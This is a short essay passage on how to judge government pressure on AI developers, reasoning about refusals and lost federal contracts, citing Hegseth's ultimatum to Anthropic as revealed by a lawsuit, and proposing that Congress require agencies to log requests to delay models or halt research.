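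How the government treats companies that refuse its requests would be better evidence of its power over private research than how many comply, since a company may comply because it agrees. Suppose five developers get the same request, two refuse, and exactly those two lose federal contracts the next year. If officials had picked two of the five at random, they would have picked that pair one time in ten. With so few companies, even a perfect match would at most suggest that the two lost their contracts because they refused.

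Internal records are better evidence. The public knows the exact terms of Hegseth's ultimatum largely because Anthropic sued and a judge wrote them down. Nobody has published the NSA's request about cryptography, if the agency ever put one in writing. Congress could get such records without a lawsuit by requiring agencies to log every request to delay a model or stop a line of research, with the legal basis, the end date and the company's answer.
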